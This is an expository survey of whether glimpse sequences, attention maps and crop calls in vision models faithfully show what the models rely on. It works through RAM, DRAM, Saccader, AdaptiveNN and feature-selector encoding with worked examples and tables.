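# Whether attention and glimpse patterns of trained visual models show what the models use

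## What a record of looking can and cannot tell

A vision model takes in an image as a grid of pixels and produces an output, such as a label, a caption or the answer to a question. Most vision models process every pixel at once. Some also leave a visible record of the places in the image they drew on, and people commonly read that record as showing what the output depends on. Saying that a model "looks" somewhere is shorthand for certain pixels entering a computation, or entering it with more weight than others.

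One such trace is the glimpse sequence. A *glimpse* is a small window of the image that a model reads in one step. *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) describes a model that keeps an internal state, a list of numbers that summarises everything it has taken in so far. At each step, a sensor cuts out a patch around the current location, sharp in the middle and coarser further out, and the network uses the patch to update the state. One small network then uses the state to output the coordinates of the next glimpse, and another uses the same state to output the answer. *FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) finds the same basic components in current models of this type. The record is the list of glimpse coordinates, usually drawn on the image as numbered boxes.

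The *selector* is the part of a model that chooses where to look, the *policy* is its learned rule for choosing, and the *reader* is the part that turns the selected regions into an answer. *Hard attention* means that the reader receives only the selected regions. During training, the selector receives a reward of 1 when the final label is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the policy shifts towards locations that raise the reward. The reward does not depend on whether those locations would make a good explanation.

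With *soft attention*, the model receives every region of the image, gives each one a weight, and mixes the regions' features in those proportions. The mixture is the sum of the products *α*ᵢ*h*ᵢ, where *h*ᵢ is the list of numbers describing region *i*, *α*ᵢ is its weight, and all the weights add up to 1. A *vision transformer* cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector called a *token*, and mixes the tokens by soft attention, layer after layer. The weights can be drawn over the image as a heat map that is brighter where the weights are larger.

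A *vision-language model* is a language model that also takes image tokens and answers questions about the image. Such models often miss small objects in large, crowded pictures, so developers have trained some of them to make *crop calls*, which are written requests to have one region cut out, enlarged and returned to the model. The record of looking is then a list of the rectangles the model requested. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) credits OpenAI's o3 with popularising the practice and names nine other models trained to do it. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) audits the technique in six models. Five use a fixed crop-and-zoom tool, and the sixth, Thyme, writes Python code that does the cropping.

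People who build glimpse models present the record of glimpses as an advantage of the design. Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *EVA*, call it an "auditable record" of the evidence a model selected. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*, describe their model's fixations as a "critical window" into its decisions. In their pneumonia example, a model trained only on diagnostic labels placed its glimpses on the lung lesions, in agreement with clinicians. Harvey, Teng and Wood (2019), in *Near-Optimal Glimpse Sequences for Improved Hard Attention Neural Network Training*, are more cautious. In their impact statement, they list interpretability as one reason to want hard attention, because an output is easier to understand if one knows which part of the image informed it. They add that people may trust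 such systems more, and that researchers have yet to establish whether this trust is justified.

### Convincing and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about language models, is the usual source for the distinction between *plausibility* and *faithfulness*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. For an attention map or glimpse record, faithfulness means how closely the marked places match what determines the output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. Because the judge takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, one that is convincing but unfaithful may be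 the worst kind to provide.

An explanation can help people do better work even if it is false about the model, so its helpfulness doesn't show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, because they could recognise correct outputs by the sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights wouldn't show how the model reached those outputs. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of the explanation, because a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also think that when people call a design inherently interpretable, somebody still has to verify that claim.

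In the pneumonia result, agreement with clinicians establishes plausibility because it shows that the glimpses land where an expert would point. It also suggests that lesions, or something that occurs with them, helped the score, since a policy that learned from labels alone would be unlikely to find lesions otherwise. It does not show whether the diagnosis on a given scan came from the lesion.

A map can also be valuable because it is implausible. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a heat map that an analyst computes after the fact, from how strongly the score for a class responds to features late in the network. The researchers applied it to a network that classified people as doctors or nurses, and the maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female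 doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. Anyone who graded the first maps by whether they highlighted sensible evidence, such as a stethoscope, would have rated them poorly even though they were informative.

It is easy to confuse what a model uses with what a human finds relevant, even for people who set out to separate the two. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020), a study of attention in text models, starts from the standard definition of faithfulness and makes it precise by supposing that each text divides into relevant and irrelevant words, "where relevance is defined by the judgment of a human reading the text". On that definition, a model that relied on an irrelevant word, and whose attention weights showed that reliance, would count as unfaithful.

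Human intuition is also an uncertain guide to what helps a network. Harvey and colleagues trained networks to name 200 species of bird from five small glimpses. They guided part of one network's training with sequences that went to the beak, eye, forehead, belly and feet, in that order, and part of another's with sequences computed to reduce uncertainty about the species as fast as possible. The beak-first network reached 52.0% accuracy and the other 55.4%, while a network with the same pretraining but no guidance about locations reached 56.3%. The gaps are small and come from one dataset, but they give no support to the idea that a network should look at the beak because a birdwatcher would.

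### What "uses" can mean

A simpler, invented example shows why it is hard to tell what a model uses. A classifier sorts photographs into gulls and crows, and most of the gulls in its training photographs stood near water. It first scans the whole photograph, shrunk until the bird is a smudge, and then crops one sharp window. On a new photograph, the scan picks up a broad sheet of water, the classifier places the window on the bird's beak, and it outputs "gull". The record of where it looked contains only the box on the beak, not the scan that picked up the water.

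Which pixels could reach the answer depends on how the model is wired. If only the window goes on to the reader, the reader receives only beak pixels. If a summary of the scan goes along with the window, every pixel in the photograph reaches the reader in blurred form, including the water. The box on the beak looks the same in both cases, so one has to check the equations to tell them apart. Published models differ. The network of Harvey and colleagues never receives the full image, while Hassler and colleagues describe a family of models whose first glimpse is typically the whole image at low resolution. EVA's equations join features from a coarse peripheral view to those of the sharp crop, and both go on towards the classifier, so a box drawn around the crop understates what the classifier received.

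Altering pixels and measuring how the answer changes helps show which ones a network uses. Its wiring shows only which pixels it could use, because a network can receive pixels and multiply them by almost nothing. Suppose a classifier gives a photo of a gull near water a "gull" score of 0.95, with its window marking the beak. If the window stays in place, replacing the water with sand lowers the score to 0.30, but restoring the water and painting in a crow's beak lowers it only to 0.93. This classifier recognised the gull by the water, and the beak marked by the window hardly mattered.

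To learn which pixels determined where the model looked, one can replace the water with sand and let the selector choose freely. If the window jumps from the beak to the tail, the water influenced the selector's choice. This can happen even in the version whose reader never receives a pixel of water. The box shows only the place the selector chose, not what led to the choice. Sometimes nothing in the image led to it. When Harvey and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces, each network put its first glimpse at the same spot on every test image, because it had to choose that spot before receiving any pixels.

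Papers often answer one of these questions and treat the others as settled too. *Saccader* (Elsayed, Kornblith and Le, 2019) argues that its selector's wide view does not affect interpretability, because the path that classifies still takes in only 77 by 77 pixels at a time. This argument addresses which pixels can feed into the answer, but leaves open what in the image led the selector to choose that location.

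An example from text shows that a record of what a model's final component received can omit the input that decided the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, imagine a film review that praises a documentary about Iran and expresses disappointment only at its short length. A selector picks words from the review, and a second component, the reader, judges the review from those words alone. The selector predicts "negative" because the word "Iran" is associated with negative reviews in this example, but it passes on only the word "disappointed". The reader then outputs "negative". The highlight is faithful by the standard then common in that literature, since the reader provably received nothing else. Yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the verdict positive.

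### Necessary and sufficient

A region is *necessary* for an answer if the answer changes when the region is removed. It is *sufficient* if the answer stays the same when only that region is shown. In the gull example, if the scan does reach the reader and the window stays on the beak throughout, four quite different classifiers could produce the same box.

| What the classifier learned | Answer with the beak painted out | Answer with the water painted out | Beak necessary? | Beak sufficient? |
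|---|---|---|---|---|
| The beak decides | changes | stays | yes | yes |
| The water decides | stays | changes | no | no |
| Either cue is enough | stays | stays | no | yes |
| Both cues must be present | changes | changes | yes | no |

When either cue alone is enough, painting out one region at a time wrongly suggests that neither matters. A heat map represents the last two rows poorly for a related reason. It gives each region its own number, which assumes that regions contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this as one of the unstated assumptions behind tests of faithfulness, and they decline to endorse it.

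Real models give scores, so necessity and sufficiency come in degrees. If *f*(*x*) is the model's score for its answer on image *x*, the drop from *f*(*x*) to the score with region *R* removed measures how necessary *R* was, and the drop from *f*(*x*) to the score with only *R* left measures how far *R* falls short of being sufficient. Researchers who work on text call these measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and deletion and insertion tests are similar measures for images. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree too. They expect that no explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify, so they ask whether one is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

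For crop calls, *$R^2$* (2026), a study of redundant zooming, judges necessity by what a careful observer could have made out without the crop. Its annotation instructions label a crop redundant if the decisive content was already clear in the original image or in earlier crops. They also caution against calling a crop necessary merely because the model pointed at the correct region, which is useful because a well-aimed crop looks persuasive. But a model might need an enlargement that a careful observer would not, or ignore one that the observer would have needed, and only a test on the model's own answers can show whether this happened.

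### Correlation and intervention

Suppose that over a thousand photographs the gull classifier is right far more often when its window lands on the beak. The beak may supply the answer, but there are two other possible explanations. In a large, clear photograph the beak is easier to find and the bird is easier to name, so correct answers would coincide with windows on the beak even if the window's contents had no effect on the answer. Or the scan may already have produced the answer "gull", which led the selector to send the window to the beak. An intervention separates these possibilities by keeping the photograph the same, forcing the window somewhere else, and checking whether the answer changes. Some interventions hide part of the picture instead, which may make it unlike anything in the training data, so a fair test also hides a random region of the same size for comparison.

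Selvaraju and colleagues measured how well heat maps predict the result of an intervention. They masked patches of each of 2,510 images, recorded how much the network's score changed, and compared those changes with several kinds of heat map. On a scale where 1 means that the two rank the patches identically and 0 means that they are unrelated, the researchers' own method, Grad-CAM, scored 0.254 and a finer-grained variant scored 0.261, while earlier methods scored 0.168 to 0.220. They concluded that their maps were the most faithful available. The comparison supports that ranking, but a correlation of about 0.26 means that even the best of these maps gave only a rough idea of what masking would do.

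The masking may cause some of the mismatch. Hiding one patch at a time has little effect when a second patch carries the same cue, so a map that marked both patches could be right and still score poorly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, treats the problem as general because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Every test of faithfulness is therefore a proxy with its own assumptions, and results can vary across tasks and models.

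## How glimpse models choose where to look, and what reaches the answer

A glimpse model's equations show the routes by which image information can reach its answer. They specify which pixels enter the reader, whether the reader also receives the coordinates of each glimpse, and what the selector had received when it chose those coordinates. The coordinates matter because they can carry information about the pixels used to compute them, even if those pixels never reach the reader.

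### The Recurrent Attention Model

The model that Mnih and colleagues described in 2014 is the Recurrent Attention Model, or RAM. They tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels. For harder versions of the task, they pasted a digit at a random place in a larger image and scattered fragments of other digits around it. RAM works in five steps, and repeats the first four for every glimpse:

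1. The *glimpse sensor* takes the current coordinates and cuts out one or more square patches centred on them. Each patch is twice as wide as the one before. The sensor shrinks them all to the size of the smallest, so only the smallest stays sharp.
2. The *glimpse network* converts the patches into one list of numbers and the coordinates into another, and adds the two together. Without the coordinates, a horizontal stroke at the top of a 7 would be hard to distinguish from one at the bottom of a 2.
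3. The *core network* combines the result with the previous state to produce a new state of 256 numbers.
4. The *location network* computes a point from the state. The model then draws the next coordinates at random from a bell curve centred on that point, so training also covers nearby places.
5. After the last glimpse, a classifier computes a probability for each digit from the same state.

Most of RAM learns by backpropagation, the standard training method, which works backwards from the error in the label to find how a small change in each parameter would alter that error. The location network can't learn this way, because the random draw of coordinates interrupts the calculation. Mnih and colleagues train it with REINFORCE, a rule that dates from 1992. For glimpse locations, the rule is:

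∇*J* ≈ (1/*M*) Σᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(*l*ₜⁱ | *h*ₜⁱ) × (*R*ⁱ − *b*ₜⁱ)

- *J* is the reward the model earns on average, and ∇*J* is the direction in which to change the parameters so that *J* rises fastest. The exact average would run over every possible sequence of glimpses, so the rule estimates it from *M* sample runs, numbered *i*.
- π(*l*ₜⁱ | *h*ₜⁱ) is the probability that the policy gave to the location it drew at step *t* of run *i*, when the state was *h*ₜⁱ. The gradient of its logarithm is the change in the parameters that would make the same choice more likely next time.
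- *R*ⁱ is the reward for the run, 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one.
- *b*ₜⁱ is the baseline, a prediction from the current state of the reward the run will earn. Subtracting it makes the updates less erratic without changing their average.

If the baseline is 0.8, a correct answer multiplies the change by 0.2 and makes the chosen locations slightly more likely. A wrong answer multiplies it by −0.8 and makes them much less likely.

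The rule gives every glimpse in a run the same reward, whether or not it helped. If a glimpse's location makes no difference to the answer, its updates cancel out over many runs, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. A trained policy can therefore include glimpses that contribute nothing, and they look like all the others when drawn on the image.

In RAM's simplest test, most of the glimpses contributed to the answer. With one glimpse, an 8 by 8 pixel patch at a random place, the model got 42.85% of the digits wrong. The error fell to 6.27% with two glimpses and 1.29% with six, about the same as the 1.35% of a small network that received the whole image. Six patches contain at most 384 of the image's 784 pixels, so RAM matched that network with less than half of the image.

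Image information reaches RAM's answer only through the patches. The model also receives the patch coordinates, but these add nothing from elsewhere in the image, because the first location is random and the selector computes later ones from a state that earlier patches produced. A pixel outside every patch therefore cannot have affected the answer or the choice of locations.

But this guarantee covers only what lies outside the widest patch. For cluttered images of 60 by 60 pixels, the sensor cut patches 12, 24 and 48 pixels wide, so a single glimpse near the middle covered 64% of the image. For images of 100 by 100 pixels, it added a fourth patch, 96 pixels wide, which could cover 92%. The record of glimpses in those experiments therefore rules out very little of the image as a source of the answer.

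### DRAM and the context image

RAM has to place its first glimpse before it has seen any of the image. *Multiple Object Recognition with Visual Attention* (Ba, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu, 2015) introduced a successor, the Deep Recurrent Attention Model (DRAM), to read several objects in one image, such as the digits of a house number. Unlike RAM, DRAM uses a *context image*, a small, blurred copy of the whole picture, to choose where to place its first glimpse.

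Ba and colleagues expected the classifier to take a "short cut" by learning from the blurred context image, which would be easier than combining several glimpses. To prevent this, they split the model's state into two layers. The lower layer starts as all zeros, and each update combines the latest glimpse with the layer's previous value. The classifier reads only this layer. The upper layer starts from the context image, and each update combines the lower layer with the upper layer's previous value. The selector reads only the upper layer. Information passes from the lower layer to the upper one but not directly back.

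The equations support the claim that the context image affects the answer only through the choice of locations. But the coordinates of each location both determine which patch the model cuts out and enter the glimpse network, which multiplies the patch's features by features computed from the coordinates. The blurred context image can therefore influence the classifier without relying on the content of any patch, because it shapes the upper layer, which produces the coordinates that go into the lower layer. This route carries only two numbers per glimpse, but a selector could in principle use them to pass on the answer itself, which is the problem of encoding.

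Ba and colleagues measured how much the context image helped. They put two digits in a noisy 100 by 100 pixel image, allowed four glimpses, and asked for the pair. RAM got 9% wrong, DRAM without a context image 7%, and the full DRAM 5%. Better aim is the obvious explanation for the drop from 7% to 5%, since the context image is a blurred copy that shows roughly where the digits are, but the comparison can't confirm this because the glimpse coordinates might also have carried some information about the digits' identities.

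DRAM's record guarantees less than RAM's, because a pixel outside every patch can change the answer by moving a glimpse or changing the coordinates that accompany it. Such a pixel still cannot reach the classifier as image content.

In the house-number tests, too, a picture of one sequence of glimpses would show only part of what went into DRAM's more accurate answers. With a single sequence, DRAM misread 5.1% of the numbers. Averaging the predictions from several randomly drawn sequences reduced this to 4.4%, and adding a second model that read from right to left reduced it to 3.9%, just below the 3.96% of the best conventional network at the time.

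### When glimpses after the first add little

Sermanet, Frome and Real (2014), in *Attention for Fine-Grained Categorization*, took DRAM's two-layer design to ordinary photographs. They gave it a much stronger image network and trained it to name 120 breeds of dog. Each glimpse could include patches at up to three scales, with sides equal to a quarter, a half and the whole of the photograph's shorter side. The researchers varied the scales and the number of glimpses, and measured accuracy in per cent:

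| Patches in each glimpse | 1 glimpse | 2 glimpses | 3 glimpses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and sharp only | 43.5 | 48.3 | 49.6 |
| Medium only | 70.1 | 72.3 | 72.8 |
| Wide and blurred only | 70.3 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| All three | 76.3 | 76.5 | 76.8 |

In the best version, the second and third glimpses together added half a percentage point. With only narrow patches, they added about six, so later glimpses could help when the first missed most of the photograph. When each glimpse includes a patch as wide as the photograph's shorter side, the first glimpse already covers most of the picture. The small box on the dog's face is then the sharpest part of the model's input, which also includes a blurred copy of most of the scene.

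While preparing the image network, Sermanet and colleagues found that the lowest-resolution patch, taken alone, usually gave the best results, and they worried that the network might learn to rely on it entirely. They therefore trained the network to classify from each scale separately as well as from combinations, so that every scale stayed useful. This makes the network less likely to ignore the sharp patch, but it does not show how much the answer for a given dog depends on that patch.

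The narrow version shows that a well-placed glimpse can still be insufficient. Without being trained on where the dogs were, it most often put its single glimpse on or near the dog's face, but it still named the wrong breed more than half the time. When a photograph contained two dogs, the glimpse often landed halfway between them. Sermanet and colleagues think this happens because the selector outputs a single pair of coordinates, which encourages it to average two good targets. If so, someone reading the record might look for a clue in the gap between the dogs when that location is only an average of the two targets.

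### Saccader

Elsayed and colleagues designed Saccader in 2019 to limit what the reader receives much more strictly. Its image network computes a separate set of features for each 77-by-77-pixel patch. The patches start 8 pixels apart, so a 224-by-224-pixel image has 19 rows of 19 positions, or 361 possible locations. For each patch, the network also computes *logits*, raw scores for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

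The selector takes the features of all 361 patches, mixes information from neighbouring patches, scores every location, and picks the highest-scoring one. It then marks that location as used and picks again. The answer is the average of the logits from the chosen patches. The reader receives no coordinates, and no running state connects one glimpse to the next.

Training has three stages, and all of them use only the image labels:

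1. The image network learns to classify from the average of the logits at all 361 locations.
2. The selector learns to list locations in order of their largest logit, starting with the patch that produces the strongest response to any category.
3. The whole model trains together on six glimpses. REINFORCE rewards the selector when the averaged answer is right, while the ordinary label error continues to train the image network.

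The second stage gives the selector a sensible starting policy, which Elsayed and colleagues found necessary for high accuracy. They also tested the ordering by logits as a policy on its own. With few glimpses, it did much better than choosing locations at random, but it improved slowly with more of them because its choices clustered around a few strong features. The fully trained selector spread its glimpses more widely and was more accurate.

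The most accurate version of Saccader used a separate, more powerful classifier, NASNet. Saccader chose locations on a 224 by 224 pixel image, and NASNet classified the matching patches from a sharper 331 by 331 pixel copy. With six glimpses, which covered 29.47% of the image, NASNet ranked the correct category first for 75.03% of images. The coverage figure includes only what NASNet received, since Saccader had already processed the whole image to choose the locations.

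It also shows that the glimpses overlapped a lot, since six non-overlapping patches of that size would cover about 70% of the image, more than twice the actual figure. Saccader is prevented only from revisiting the exact same location, and a patch 8 pixels to the side shares about 90% of its pixels with the original. Six boxes on a Saccader image can therefore contain far fewer than six independent pieces of evidence.

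In Saccader, the whole image determines which patches the model chooses, and the pixels inside those patches determine the logits. Once the locations are fixed, no pixel outside the patches can change the answer. Because the answer is a plain average over the patches, one can also calculate exactly how much each patch added to each category's score. RAM and DRAM don't allow this breakdown, because their recurrent states mix the glimpses together.

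The second route is much harder to inspect. The selector's input contains enough information to compute the logits of all 361 patches before it picks six. Suppose most patches in a photograph favour "crow" and a few favour "gull". If the selector picks the few, the answer will be "gull", and the record will show six patches that do support it. The boxes would correctly mark what the reader averaged, but the selection would have determined which bird was the answer.

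Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their conclusion, where they write that "the patch selection process remains difficult to interpret" because the selector has access to the entire image. This is more guarded than their claim that the selector's wide view does no harm.

### AdaptiveNN and other recent models

These accuracies are now out of date. In 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that their model, AdaptiveNN, reached 82.2% accuracy on ImageNet with four glimpses per image. The model also stops early when it predicts that more glimpses would help little. It needed about a fifth of the computation of a conventional network of the same type to reach the same accuracy.

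AdaptiveNN begins with a *glance*, in which a network processes a shrunken copy of the whole image and produces a grid of features. The selector uses this grid to choose a location. A second network processes a sharp patch at that location, and the model adds the patch's features to the nearby cells of the grid. After the last patch, the model's final layers compute the answer from the whole grid.

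AdaptiveNN glances at the whole image at low resolution, so Wang and colleagues' statement that it "never senses the visual environment in its entirety" is true only at full resolution. Information from this blurred image reaches the answer in three ways. The features from the glance stay in the grid, so they reach the answer directly, by the route that Ba and colleagues had blocked in DRAM. The glance also guides the choice of patches. Finally, before the second network processes a patch, the model adds information to it from the matching part of the grid, so even the features of a sharp patch depend partly on the glance and on earlier patches.

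In AdaptiveNN, the boxes show where the model got fine detail, but coarse information, such as the colour of a background or the outline of a large object, could have come from any part of the image.

With only a coarse glance at the image and no glimpses, this version of AdaptiveNN reached 74.2% accuracy. One glimpse raised that to 79.6%, two to 81.0%, and four to 82.2%. The glimpses add eight points overall, but for roughly three-quarters of the images the model could already name the category from the glance. On those images, a box around a bird's head need not mark anything the answer depended on. The accuracy without glimpses comes partly from the training method, which also pushes the model's early answers to match its final one.

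When Wang and colleagues set a very small computing budget, the model took an average of 0.09 glimpses per image and was right 75.7% of the time. At that average, at least 91% of the images received no glimpse, so the model usually answered without leaving a record of looking.

AdaptiveNN's training rewards useful glimpses more directly than RAM's did. RAM gives every glimpse in a run the same reward, while AdaptiveNN rewards each glimpse for the reduction in error it brings, plus a discounted share of later reductions. On ImageNet the discount is one half, so a glimpse is also credited with half of the improvement from the next glimpse and a quarter of that from the one after.

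To check whether the policy picks informative places, the team trained classifiers on the glimpse features alone and compared several ways of choosing locations. AdaptiveNN's policy gave significantly higher accuracy than all the alternatives, including locations taken from Grad-CAM heat maps. This is good evidence that the chosen patches contain useful information about the label, but it doesn't establish how much the full model relies on them, because that model also has the glance.

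For one task, Wang and colleagues had a model find particular small digits among six to ten in an image. The model answered from the glimpse features alone, because the glance, a blurred copy of the image, shows little about which digit is which. It found exactly the right set of digits about 90% of the time, while RAM and DRAM generally did so around 20% of the time. The glance could at most help to choose locations, so the boxes support stronger conclusions about what the model used than those in the ImageNet version, even though both models have the same name.

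Other recent designs also let coarse information reach the answer. EVA (Pan and colleagues, 2026) has two recurrent layers like DRAM but reverses their roles. The lower layer controls the next glimpse and feeds the upper layer through an adjustable gate, and the upper layer produces the answer. The gate therefore lets some of the information that guided the choice of glimpse reach the classifier, whereas in DRAM that information could get there only as coordinates. Another model, MRAM, adds a wide blurred crop to the sharp one in some settings, according to *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (2026).

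*A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) notes that low-resolution features from the periphery contributed most to the accuracy of an earlier model, Foveater, which made it hard to judge how well the model chose its glimpses. Pan and colleagues describe a related difficulty, in which a stronger image network can raise accuracy while reducing the need for informative glimpses, until the glimpse policy collapses. The dog-breed results fit this pattern, although the wide patches may explain them as much as the stronger network does.

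The main models differ in ways that a set of boxes drawn on an image would not reveal:

| Model | What the selector receives | Pixels that enter the reader | Does the reader receive locations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAM, one patch per glimpse | earlier glimpses | sharp patches | yes |
| RAM, several patches per glimpse | earlier glimpses | sharp patches and blurred surroundings | yes |
| DRAM | blurred whole image and earlier glimpses | sharp patches and blurred surroundings | yes |
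| Saccader | whole image | chosen patches | no |
| AdaptiveNN on ImageNet | blurred whole image and earlier glimpses | blurred whole image and sharp patches | yes, through where it adds the features |

Only the one-patch version of RAM restricts both the selector and the reader to narrow windows, and Mnih and colleagues used it on centred digits. Among models that work on photographs, the bird networks of Harvey and colleagues come closest to this restriction.

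## How the choice of location can carry the answer

The two coordinates that accompany each DRAM glimpse can carry an answer, because a label contains very little information. If the selector can identify the digit from the blurred context image, it can send the glimpse to the top left for a 3 and to the bottom right for an 8. A reader that receives the coordinates can then learn to answer from them and ignore the patch. This is *encoding*, in which the model passes the answer through its choice of regions instead of through their content. The record of such a model's glimpses correctly shows where the patches came from, but the model does not base its answer on the patches.

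The theory of encoding comes from work on *feature selectors*. These are networks that pick out the few inputs (pixels, words or entries in a table) that matter for one particular prediction, so that a person can read the selection as an explanation. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods that train a selector and a reader together. Both networks adjust to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average over the training data:

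log *q*(*y* | *m*(*x*, *s*)) − *λR*(*s*)

- *x* is the input, a list of *D* features, and *y* is its correct label.
- *s* is the selection, a string of *D* zeros and ones that the selector computes from *x*.
- *m*(*x*, *s*) is the masked input. It keeps the features marked 1 and replaces the others with a symbol that means "hidden".
- *q* is the probability that the reader gives to the correct label when it receives the masked input.
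- *R*(*s*) grows with the number of features kept, and *λ* sets the price of keeping them.

The formula rewards correct labels and short selections, but it has no term that requires the label to come from the values of the kept features. The masked input gives the reader those values and also shows which features the selector hid.

### One feature is enough

Lemma 1 of the paper applies when the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than features, and every extra feature carries a penalty. Under those conditions, the best-scoring selector and reader keep at most one feature.

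The proof constructs a selector and a reader that do this. For handwritten digits, the selector classifies the image itself, then keeps pixel 1 if the digit is a 0, pixel 2 if it is a 1, and so on. The reader needs only a ten-row table that maps the kept pixel's position to a digit. This pair predicts perfectly, so a pair that keeps more pixels incurs a larger penalty without predicting any better.

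A companion result shows that when labels are uncertain, the selector can make each possible selection stand for a different list of label probabilities. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so there are 307,721 ways to select two or fewer. That is enough for the selector to pass on a finely graded forecast, again without the reader using any pixel's value.

Lemma 1 describes the best possible score. Training may not reach it, and the selector must be powerful enough to classify the image by itself. Jethani and colleagues showed that the choice of location can carry the answer in practice with L2X, a published method that keeps a fixed number of features. They let L2X keep a single pixel of each MNIST digit, and its reader classified 96.0% of the test digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that received all 784 pixels. The brightness of one pixel cannot separate ten digits that well,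 so the reader must have used the pixel's position.

### Inputs that decide what else matters

Lemma 2 concerns features that matter only because they determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain who have a blood test for troponin, a marker of heart injury. If the result is abnormal, a heart scan helps to predict whether the patient will survive. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A jointly trained selector can keep the heart scan for some patients and the X-ray for others. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which of the two it receives, so keeping troponin as well would add a feature without improving the prediction.

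Suppose a decision tree generates the label and each branch ends in a different set of features. The best-scoring pair of selector and reader then leaves out every feature that appears only at the branching points. A glimpse model could do the same with birds. Its selector might place the window on the bill when the background is water and on the wing when it is woodland. Each box would mark a part of the bird that the reader used, but no box would mark the background, even though the background determined how the reader interpreted the patch.

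Jethani and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with eleven random numbers per case, where the sign of the eleventh decided which of two formulas produced the label. Across three such datasets, L2X kept the eleventh number in 24% to 62% of cases. INVASE, a similar method in which the number of kept features can vary, kept it in 38% to 47%. A pair with the best possible score would never have kept it. The researchers attributed the difference to incomplete training in INVASE and, in L2X, to a limit on kept features that left room for one it did not need.

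Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, extended the analysis to *switch features*, which matter only through the range their value falls into. In their example, a café's profit depends on one set of drinks below 20°C and on another set above it. The selector can hide the temperature on every warm day and keep it on every cold one, so the reader can use the hiding itself as a sign that the day is warm. Accuracy stays the same, and the selector reveals one fewer feature on each warm day. Their theorem shows that this arrangement scores better than always keeping the temperature. The theorem requires neither Lemma 1's limit on the number of classes nor Lemma 2's condition that the branches use different features.

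The theorem also proves that some pair leaves out the switch feature at least as often as the feature's most common range occurs, which is half the time for a number that is equally likely to be positive or negative. Ellinson and colleagues point out that training may not find such a pair. In the experiments, INVASE identified the switch feature in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, close to what such a pair would produce. Nearly all of the relevant features that INVASE missed were switch features. It found 83% to 90% of all relevant features, and would have found at least 99.8% if it had always identified the switch feature correctly.

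### How much a location can carry

A choice among *N* options carries at most log₂ *N* bits of information. Saccader, the model of Elsayed and colleagues, has 361 possible locations, so one location can carry about 8.5 bits. This is slightly less than the roughly 10 bits needed to identify one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. An ordered pair of different locations has 129,960 possibilities and can carry about 17 bits, so the locations of two glimpses could in principle identify any category, whatever the patches contained. For the ten MNIST digits, which need 3.3 bits, one location would be enough.

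These figures are upper limits. A model can use locations as a code only if its selector receives information that its reader lacks and its reader can detect which location the selector chose. Training must also adjust the two together so that they use the same code.

In RAM, the selector and the classifier work from the same state, so the selector has no extra information to pass on. In Saccader, the reader receives no coordinates and averages the patches' logits regardless of order, so it cannot decode the answer from the patches' positions. On ImageNet, AdaptiveNN's reader already receives the blurred image directly, so information encoded in the choice of locations could add little.

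DRAM meets all the conditions. The two-digit task of Ba and colleagues has 55 possible answers, because digit order does not count. Naming one takes less than 6 bits, and the model has four glimpses to convey it. *NEURO-DRAM* (2019), a later brain-scan classifier that its developers present as interpretable, also multiplies patch features by location features.

It is less clear whether training would push a glimpse model towards a code. The preference for encoding in Lemma 1 comes from the penalty on features, and most glimpse models take a fixed number of glimpses without a penalty. If the patches contain enough to answer correctly, a model that reads them scores just as well as one that uses a code. Encoding would help when the patches are too few or too small to determine the answer but the selector's own view is good enough to do so. RAM-style training also draws each location at random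 around the intended point. This would blur a code that relied on small differences in position, such as one with a thousand closely packed locations, but a code with ten well-separated locations would survive.

### Choosing evidence for an answer

Saccader's reader cannot use a location code, but its selector could still influence the answer by picking patches that favour one class. To see how large this effect can be, suppose a photograph has nine patches and the model must choose between "gull" and "crow". Six patches favour crow, each with a logit of 3 for crow and 1 for gull. The other three favour gull, each with a logit of 4 for gull and 1 for crow. The reader averages the logits of the chosen patches and converts the averages into probabilities with a softmax.

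| Patches chosen | Average gull logit | Average crow logit | Probability of gull |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 2.00 | 2.33 | 42% |
| The three that favour gull | 4.00 | 1.00 | 95% |
| Three that favour crow | 1.00 | 3.00 | 12% |
| One that favours gull, two that favour crow | 2.00 | 2.33 | 42% |

Given the same photograph, the same reader can answer "gull" with high confidence, or "crow" with high or low confidence, depending on which three patches it receives. Only 19 of the 84 possible sets of three patches produce "gull", so a random choice would give that answer about 23% of the time.

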